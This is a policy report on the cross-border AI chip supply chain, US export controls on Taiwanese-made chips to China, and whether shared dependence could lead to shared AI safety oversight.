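# Whether shared AI chip supply chains need shared safety oversight

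## How AI chips are made across borders, and what oversight can mean

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence systems. The best known is Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022. Developers link thousands of them in data centres, and people in the field call their combined processing power "compute". No single country makes an AI chip. Typically, an American company designs it, a Taiwanese company manufactures it with Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and South Korean companies supply most of its memory. The finished chip may be installed in a data centre in Texas, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates.

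National safety oversight means one state's rules on how companies develop, test and deploy powerful AI, and it reaches roughly as far as that state's jurisdiction. Shared safety oversight would be a set of rules that two or more states accept, with an agreed way to check that each state follows them. Very little of it exists. Whether the shared supply chain is a reason to build more depends on what the chain allows a government to do, which depends on how the chips are made.

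### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no chip factory. Its engineers in California and elsewhere lay out the chip's 80 billion transistors with electronic design automation, software for drawing, simulating and checking circuits. Two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, and the British company Arm together hold more than 60% of the market for that software and 70% of the market for ready-made circuit blocks, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*.

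Nvidia leads in AI chip design, but the size of its lead depends on which chips are counted. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts its share at 65.5% of the AI compute that five large suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s. Google followed with 976,000, ahead of AMD (226,000), Amazon (221,000) and Huawei (132,000), the only Chinese company of the five. The OECD cites a share above 80%, but only for graphics processing units, the type Nvidia sells. That figure excludes the custom chips that Google and Amazon build mainly for their own data centres. Customers who leave Nvidia also have to give up CUDA, the software layer that has become the industry standard for programming AI chips.

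A lithography machine then uses light to project the design onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Older "immersion" machines use light of 193 nanometres. They can still produce chips of the 7-nanometre generation, as TrendForce (2025) explains, but below that the repeated exposures become hard to sustain because they raise costs and reduce the share of working chips. Factories make the H100, a 5-nanometre-class chip, with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of EUV machines. Tom's Hardware, in *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, puts ASML's share of all lithography at about 83% and counts 48 EUV and 131 immersion machines shipped in 2025. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, sell only older types.

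A chip factory also needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML as the year's largest equipment maker, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Tokyo Electron is Japanese, while Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, and much of US export law depends on these nationalities.

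Fabrication happens mostly in Taiwan, at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* estimates that TSMC took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives a similar share for TSMC, 72.5%, one quarter earlier. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expected only 44% for the year, but for a much wider market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. All of these figures combine AI chips with chips for phones and cars. For AI chips alone, the OECD repeats a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that 99% of the world's supply uses TSMC technology. That is the company's claim about itself, and Huawei's output suggests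 that the true share is now somewhat lower.

An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked right beside the processor, shortens the wait. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American company Micron at 18%. The first two are South Korean, and together they hold more than four fifths. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so orders can evidently move fast among the three. No newcomer gained from the shift, though China's CXMT rose from 4% to 10% of the market for ordinary memory over the same year.

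Packaging joins an AI chip's processor and memory stacks on one base. Companies such as ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, and JCET and Tongfu of China routinely package ordinary chips, but AI chips are difficult enough to package that TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly do it themselves. Published market shares are scarce, but capacity is clearly tight. Zeng reports that TSMC raised its monthly target for CoWoS, its packaging process for AI chips, to 125,000 wafers, and Counterpoint Research still found that demand for advanced packaging exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026.

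Contract manufacturers then mount the packaged chips in servers. The main ones, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, are Taiwanese and have factories in several countries. The American brands Dell and Supermicro also sell finished servers. A buyer who loses one of these suppliers can go to another.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but doubts that it reaches the millions of chips needed to substantially close the gap. Ownership also doesn't reliably show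 where chips are located, since an American company's data centre may be in Ireland or Singapore.

A chokepoint is a step that one or a few suppliers control and that others cannot quickly replace. EUV lithography is the clearest case, followed by leading-edge fabrication, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Design is a less clear case because a buyer can turn from Nvidia to Google or AMD, but all three are American, so the US government has leverage over design that no single company has. Server assembly is not a chokepoint. The strongest positions are in at least four places (the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States). China also has leverage further upstream because it refines most of the world's rare earths, on which chipmaking equipment relies.

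A chokepoint also delays competitors more than it stops them. SMIC has no EUV machines but still makes AI chips for Huawei. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed.

### How the United States claims authority over foreign chips

An export control is a government rule that certain goods, software or services may go abroad only with a licence, or not at all. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces such rules. For chips it needs a number that separates data-centre processors from those in laptops and cars. The number is total processing performance, or TPP, and the formula stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

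TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these make up most of a neural network's computation. Datasheets conventionally count each one as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

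Nvidia lists the H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure counts each of the chip's roughly 495 trillion multiply-accumulates as two operations, so the H100's TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the multiplier is then 8 instead of 16, so the TPP stays about the same and a seller gains nothing by quoting a different precision. As a rough check, *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, lists 15.8k for a 700-watt chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. Those are the specifications of the H200, which pairs the H100's processor with more memory.

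In the February 2025 text, the strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has 3.3 times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this category if its "performance density", which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, scores about 19. The density test is meant to stop suppliers from avoiding the TPP threshold by replacing one large chip with several small ones. Neither test applies to chips below 4,800 if their makers don't design or market them for data centres.

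TPP measures only a chip's capacity, so it is the same whether the owner uses the chip to forecast the weather or to train a model that can break into computer networks.

Ordinary export controls cover goods leaving the United States, but an H100 may never enter the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods made in foreign factories with the help of American technology. The rule has several versions, and the one for AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, applies only to chips that meet both a product test and a destination test.

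The product test covers a chip on the control list if the chip is the direct product of certain technology or software under US jurisdiction, or if it comes from a factory in which a "major component" is the product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One American etching or inspection machine can therefore bring a foreign factory's output under the rule. Three of the five largest equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American, so an advanced factory without such a machine would be hard to find.

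The destination test applies if there is "knowledge" that the chip will go to a country in certain groups, such as China, or to a company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts. A buyer who successfully hides behind a front company can avoid the test, because the seller then lacks the knowledge.

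A chip that meets both tests is subject to American export rules, though some sales need no licence. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added new rules of this type for chipmaking equipment, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory. Through these rules the United States claims legal authority over foreign companies operating abroad, and its practical power over them comes from what it can withhold. TSMC has good reason to comply as long as it needs American tools, software and customers.

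### Denial, security and safety

Governments often defend chip rules in the name of AI safety, a term that covers at least three aims. Denial means keeping chips from someone, as when a government refuses a licence for a Chinese buyer. Security means keeping chips with the buyer who was allowed to have them, by preventing theft and diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow. Safety, in the sense that matters for oversight, means requiring people who build powerful AI to test it, assess its dangers and guard against them.

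Compliance with denial and security rules doesn't show whether chips are being used to build dangerous AI. A company could buy 20,000 H100s with every required licence, keep them in a guarded building and train a model there that can help an amateur make a pathogen, all without breaking either kind of rule. If a smuggler instead delivered a few servers to a university in a forbidden country, which ran climate simulations on them, denial and security would both have failed without anyone building a dangerous AI.

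The 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shows that a security rule can be elaborate without addressing safety. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced chip, BIS presumes it is a controlled data-centre chip. The exporter can rebut this presumption with a statement of the chip's performance from an approved designer. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest, under certain conditions, that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule makes it harder for a front company to order powerful chips under a harmless description, but it does not cover what the eventual owner does with them.

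Export controls rely on abilities that the controls themselves don't provide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineer's review of the technical means for policing chips, points out that the controls assume an ability to verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and keep restricted parties from renting equivalent compute through the cloud.

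The aims partly overlap. Fewer owners of large clusters may mean fewer people who could train a dangerous model, and supporters of denial count this as a safety benefit. But it is a benefit only if the remaining owners are careful, and denial does nothing to ensure that. The aims would be linked more directly by a condition of supply, a rule that goods go only to buyers who accept stated obligations or checks. For example, a chip licence could require the buyer to test its models and admit inspectors, so that export law would serve the purpose of safety law. TPP and the foreign direct product rule neither prevent nor require this.

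### What safety law reaches today

The most developed safety statute is the European Union's AI Act. It places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and adds stricter duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. As Ansari summarises them, the stricter duties include assessing and mitigating systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act applies when a provider puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider trained it. It therefore binds a Californian company that sells a model in France, but largely does not reach a company that trains a model in Asia and offers nothing in Europe, even if that company's chips were made with a Dutch machine.

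In the United States, the laws come from individual states. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 also applies to developers of the most capable models. Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which, by agreement with the companies, tests models before release.

These laws place no duties on ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix for the models that other people train on their products. That includes the EU's AI Act, even though ASML, which holds the most complete monopoly in the supply chain, is based in the EU. President Biden's 2023 executive order came somewhat closer to the hardware. It called for reports from developers above a compute threshold and from cloud companies with very large clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Where compute thresholds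 exist, regulators depend on what developers tell them. Ansari found no independent technical means of verifying reported training compute in the EU, the United States or Britain.

Safety law and chip law also use different measures. The EU threshold covers all the operations used to train a model, while TPP measures how much one chip can do in a second. An H100 running at 40% of its peak, a plausible rate for a large training run, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so roughly 3,200 of them would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in three months. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about a million were Chinese-owned. On paper, that is enough for about 300 such runs at once. Years of restricted access to chips have left Chinese companies with a small share of the world's compute, but they still have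 enough to train models above the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

### Dependence as a weapon and as a reason to cooperate

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how states behave when they need one another's goods. The older, liberal view is that trade gives them reasons to get along. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that commerce leads naturally to peace, because nations that trade come to depend on each other. Robert Keohane extended this idea to institutions in *After Hegemony* (1984), arguing that states with overlapping interests set up common rules because rules make it easier to bargain and to spot cheating. On this view, every state in the chip supply chain has a motive to settle disputes, because all of them lose if the chain breaks, and a forum they set up to manage supply could later take on safety.

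Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to grow lopsided, with most traffic passing through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send payment messages. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

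The chip supply chain fits this theory only in part. A bank's payments go through SWIFT every day, but a chip goes through TSMC once, and after delivery the foundry learns nothing about what the chip computes. Control of fabrication therefore gives a state a great deal of power to cut off supply but very little ability to monitor use. Data centres are a better place for monitoring. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and at what power, because they need the data for billing, and Ansari rates this as the most immediately available form of monitoring. But those records cover only the provider's own machines, so they miss a government that buys its own cluster. The power to cut off supply also weakens with use, since every ban gives the target a reason to build its own supply.

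The war between Europe's great trading partners in 1914 is a familiar difficulty for the liberal view. To address it, Dale Copeland proposed in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that dependence calms states while they expect trade to continue, but makes them more dangerous when they expect someone to cut it off. If he is right, chip controls carry a risk that no licence table records, because they lead buyers to expect another ban.

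Neither theory extends to AI safety. Farrell and Newman's theory suggests that states will use denial and surveillance. Liberals would expect agreements, though perhaps only about trade. To move from a supply deal to a common rule on testing models, states would need another motive, most obviously fear of a harm that none of them can keep out alone.

### Three questions

Shared production alone does not justify shared rules. Smartphone processors come out of the same Taiwanese factories as AI chips, yet nobody proposes a treaty on smartphone safety. National regulators can cope because a faulty phone mostly hurts the person who bought it. The case for shared oversight of powerful AI rests on the fact that a model trained in one country can do damage in many others. The supply chain matters because it may give governments a way to enforce safety rules beyond their borders, and there is now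 some evidence on whether it does.

If the United States could decide alone who gets advanced chips, it could in principle attach safety duties to every sale and rely less on other governments' consent. It has that power only if its controls hold when foreign companies and governments oppose them. American rules on chips from Taiwan, the dispute over Dutch lithography machines and China's restrictions on minerals all help show whether they do.

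A state that controls the supply of chips loses that control on delivery, so it needs another way to check what people abroad do with them. A safety duty has little force if nobody can verify compliance. Verification is especially hard when foreign customers rent chips over a network, because the user and the hardware may be in different countries. Proposals to inspect chips or build checks into them are meant to address this problem.

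This report counts dependence as leading to common safety rules only where states that need each other's goods have accepted a duty about how AI is built or tested, along with some way of checking compliance. A coalition's promise to secure supplies for its members does not meet this standard, nor does an agreement between two governments to hold talks about AI. The older treaties on nuclear material and ozone-depleting chemicals are useful comparisons because they tied trade to obligations of this kind.

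If one state could both control the supply of chips and check how they are used, it could run something like worldwide oversight by itself, though other states would have no say in the rules. If no state can do both, safety rules that apply everywhere will need cooperation between states. If the answer to the question about dependence is no, that cooperation would still be needed, but the supply chain would be unlikely to produce it on its own, and governments would have to find another reason to agree.

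## US controls on chips made in Taiwan

Since 2022, American officials have used the foreign direct product rule mainly to keep AI chips made in Taiwan out of China. They have changed the limits several times, both tightening and loosening them, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the limits.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

BIS issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800, on the scale later called TPP, and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The data rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip of the time, scored 4,992 and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes a second. About a month later, Nvidia offered Chinese customers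 the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. It later reduced the H100's data rate too and sold that version as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report of December 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had learned that chips not covered by its first rule could train models nearly as well as the chips it covered. It closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule replaced the data-exchange test with a performance density test, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch shipments through third parties. BIS added a second category below the strictest one, for data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP)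 of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. The H20 therefore met neither test for the second category, falling 32 points short on the first. But Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100's, which neither test measured.

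In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a threshold that every type then in production exceeded. The same package added 140 companies and other bodies to the Entity List, the US government's blacklist of foreign buyers, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

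BIS justified all three rules on national security grounds. *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access* names advanced weapons, faster military decisions and the surveillance of citizens as the uses BIS wanted to prevent. In the 2024 rule, BIS added that models running on high-bandwidth memory can support powerful cyberattacks and "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" who want weapons of mass destruction. AI safety regulators commonly worry about these risks too, but BIS addressed them only by restricting who could buy the memory.

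### The H20 ban and the opening to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which effectively banned those sales, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. The administration reversed its decision in July. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, but by then Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases, as iDNES.cz's *Nvidia výrazně navýšila tržby i zisk, investoři mají přesto obavy* reported that summer.

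On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The size of the advantage depends on the task. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* repeats an estimate that the H200 has roughly twice the H20's performance, but its TPP is 6.7 times as high. TPP measures raw calculation, which matters most in training. The two chips are much closer in memory speed, which often limits how fast a finished model can answer users.

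BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into law in January 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse any such licence. It then began reviewing applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is more than four times the earlier rules' 4,800 and just high enough to include AMD's competing MI325X, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists at 20,919.

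TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy applied only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumed it would refuse licenses for direct shipments from Taiwan to China. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips to the United States first, where an independent US-headquartered laboratory tested samples from every shipment. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the chips incurred a 25% tariff on entry. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this tariff applied to imports.

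### What an H200 licence required

Several conditions protected American customers. The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay orders from buyers in the United States or divert "global foundry capacity" from chips for those buyers. In practice that capacity means TSMC's production lines, so BIS was setting priorities for factories in Taiwan. Total exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, could not exceed half of what American customers had received since its launch. If US data centres had taken a million H200s, China and Macau together could receive up to 500,000.

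BIS's conditions also barred military users and any use of the chips in nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer had to describe its physical security and its procedures for screening customers, and the exporter had to list anyone in China or seven other places who would use the chips over a network.

One condition did apply to models. If the buyer rented out computing power, neither it nor its customers could transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the licence, unless BIS agreed. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. Read literally, the condition would stop a cloud customer from publishing its weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. Some safety researchers would welcome that, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its weights are public.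 But BIS wrote the condition to control who gets the model, and it applied to harmless and dangerous models alike.

No condition concerned the safety of the models that buyers trained. A Chinese company with licensed H200s didn't have to test a model for dangerous abilities, report an accident, or let anyone inspect its work. The ban on weapons uses came closest to a safety condition, but it covered only what the buyer intended.

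Few of the H200 chips reached their buyers. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more sat in storage in Hong Kong. The 600,000 figure is probably too high, unless Nvidia booked most of those sales in earlier quarters or has not booked them yet. Even at $20,000 each, that many chips would be worth $12 billion, but Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026 were only $2.4 billion. That total covers all licensed "Hopper" generation chips, including the H20, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

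On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The lost business amounts to about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had largely refused the deliveries before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA.

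### The AI Overwatch Act

The executive branch set all the policy described so far, and it can undo its own rules, as it did with the H20. Congress is now trying to write part of that policy into law. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips of the Blackwell class to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, Eastland reported for Bloomberg on December 4, 2026. The administration already bars such sales, so the immediate effect would be to prevent a president from permitting them alone. Blackwell is the generation after the H200, so the ban as Eastland describes it would leave January's licensing policy in place. The act also contains provisions against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

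The act was not yet law at that date. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval this required on December 3, but both chambers still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, though Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the previous year's bill. Eastland does not mention any duty to test or secure the models people train.

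### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

Licences and bans only work if the foundry knows whose chips it is making, and in 2024 TSMC evidently did not. That autumn the research company TechInsights took apart Huawei's main AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found that TSMC had made its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 under earlier US restrictions. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US government.

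TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped shipping to it. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that government officials put the number of dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million.

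Huawei's later processor, the 910C, joins two of these dies and performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 390 trillion per die. At that rate, two to three million dies have the rated speed of about 0.8 to 1.2 million H100s, before losses in packaging. One disguised customer may have obtained nearly as much rated capacity, in unpackaged dies, as Epoch AI estimates all Chinese companies together owned at the end of 2025.

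TSMC could have been deceived without being careless. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why a foundry can struggle to tell what it is making. Even an expert may find it hard to work out a chip's performance from the customer's design file. The contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file at all, because the design is the customer's most valuable secret. The customer may also be a front company.

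Packaging creates another gap. From October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a customer could order dies with 45 billion transistors each and have another company join two in one package. BIS also found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance limits, so a foundry that followed the guidance could still ship controlled chips.

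### Trusted designers

In January 2025, BIS began presuming that any chip made with a process of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer is subject to export controls. A foundry or packager that cannot rebut this presumption needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world. BIS chose the process generation as the test because a foundry knows it immediately, without having to interpret the design or trust the customer.

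The easiest way to overcome the presumption is for the chip to come from a trusted designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek, and accepts their own statements of how powerful their chips are. It also created a looser status, "authorized", for designers headquartered in Taiwan or in listed countries, mostly US partners, provided they have no Chinese parent company. An authorized designer fills in a vetting form, which lists a customer who seems to be paying too much as a warning sign, and the foundry reports the designer's orders to BIS every quarter, with product names and quantities. Designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline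 to December 31, 2026. After that date, an applicant keeps authorized status for only 180 days.

A designer that was neither approved nor authorised could still rely on an attestation, from the foundry or one of 24 approved packaging companies, that its chip was under the limit of 30 billion transistors. Chinese companies could not become approved or authorised, so they needed this attestation to keep doing business with TSMC. Xiaomi's 2025 flagship phone, for instance, has a 3-nanometre TSMC processor with about 19 billion transistors.

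A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 largely closed that route. BIS aimed it mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, but it also covers foundries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), attestations by foundries and packagers no longer suffice if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, in one of several dozen other countries already subject to licence requirements, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The added countries matter because a front company can register in Singapore as easily as in Shenzhen. Separately, a foundry now needs a licence to ship a controlled AI chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

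The new rule also affects companies with no connection to China. Israel is outside the group of countries whose designers qualify for authorised status, so Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The presumption begins at a process generation about ten years old, so it covers chips for phones and cars as well as data centres. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had put several shipments for Chinese and other designers on hold while it checked them. TSMC has not confirmed the report, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), which relays the story from Tom's Hardware.

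Under these rules, a Taiwanese company does much of the US government's screening. Only a handful of foundries can make these chips, and BIS cites this as its reason for putting the reporting duty on them. The quarterly reports also give Washington some of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, because they show who orders advanced chips and how many.

### The argument for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the H200 decision on similar grounds in January 2026. He said that selling the chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a Reuters report carried by Financial Express. In July 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said more bluntly that he wanted Chinese developers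 to become "addicted" to American technology.

The reasoning is roughly that Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs in CUDA, and rewriting those programs for Huawei's chips is slow and expensive. Huawei would also lose the revenue and practical experience it would get from large customers. China would stay dependent and a generation or two behind, and Washington could still cut it off.

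Beijing's refusal of the H200 is the most direct evidence against this. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so if even half of the reported 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong, China's government turned away compute equal to nearly a third of what its companies owned at the end of 2025. The dependence Lutnick wanted requires the consent of China's government, which wants to end it. According to BIS, Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, since long before the first of these controls.

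Even if Beijing had let the chips in, they might not have taken sales from Huawei. Huawei's output falls well short of Chinese demand, so it can sell nearly everything it makes, and an imported H200 mostly adds to China's total supply. The argument for selling would be stronger if Chinese factories had spare capacity.

Individual Chinese companies still want American chips. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical traces in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The researchers present this indirect evidence as support for earlier claims by US officials. If the researchers are right, Chinese developers kept relying on Nvidia through four years of controls,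 at some legal risk. Sales may not be needed to preserve that dependence in the short run.

### The argument for denial

Supporters of the controls say that denying China advanced chips preserves an American lead, and the figures on quantity mostly support them. Voronoi estimates that Huawei shipped 4.5% as much AI compute as Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He expected Huawei's output to grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

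Official estimates have sometimes been too low. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, they would equal about 160,000 H100s by rated speed, and by Voronoi's figures Huawei shipped nearly that much in one quarter. The stock of TSMC dies may explain part of the difference. Because of that stock, Huawei's shipments overstate what Chinese factories can make on their own, which will be clearer once the TSMC dies run out.

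The gap in quality is also wide. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, against 36,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 54,000 for its B300. Under plans Huawei published in September 2025, its next chip, the Ascend 950, would perform a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. That is a TPP of 8,000, lower than the 910C's, although the new chip has other improvements. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones and that it made up for this by linking many together. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 of the 910C. The research company SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it performs about 1.7 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's 72-chip system and uses roughly four times as much power. China can supply the electricity, but making more than five times as many chips is much harder with the machines it has.

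The controls have worked in the narrow sense that China has far less compute than it would otherwise have bought. It is less certain how much of a lead in AI this produces. DeepSeek trained a competitive model on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule, and Chinese companies have since also used smuggled and rented chips.

### Whether controls wear away the chokepoint

Gains by Huawei and the memory maker CXMT suggest that China is already replacing some of what it used to import. BIS wrote in 2024 that China was responding to the controls by funding research, new factories and domestic makers of chip equipment.

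It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, since Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before 2022. They probably mattered most to buyers. A Chinese internet company that could order A100s had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. But after Washington allowed Nvidia's H20, banned it and allowed it again within about four months, even a company that preferred Nvidia would have been unwise to plan a data centre around the chip. This is close to what Copeland's theory would predict, because buyers who expect to be cut off can turn away even while the goods are on sale. The reversals therefore undermined the strategy of denying China chips, because the sales eased its shortage, and also the strategy of selling to it, because the risk of another ban gave it reason to keep building its own.

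The erosion has gone furthest in design, where Huawei can produce a usable processor and Beijing can order companies to buy it. It has gone much less far in fabrication. Huawei's designers went to considerable trouble to get dies from TSMC even though SMIC was available at home, which suggests a large gap between the two manufacturers. The November 2026 rule may unintentionally narrow that gap by leading Chinese designers of phone and car chips to give SMIC orders that would otherwise have gone to Taiwan.

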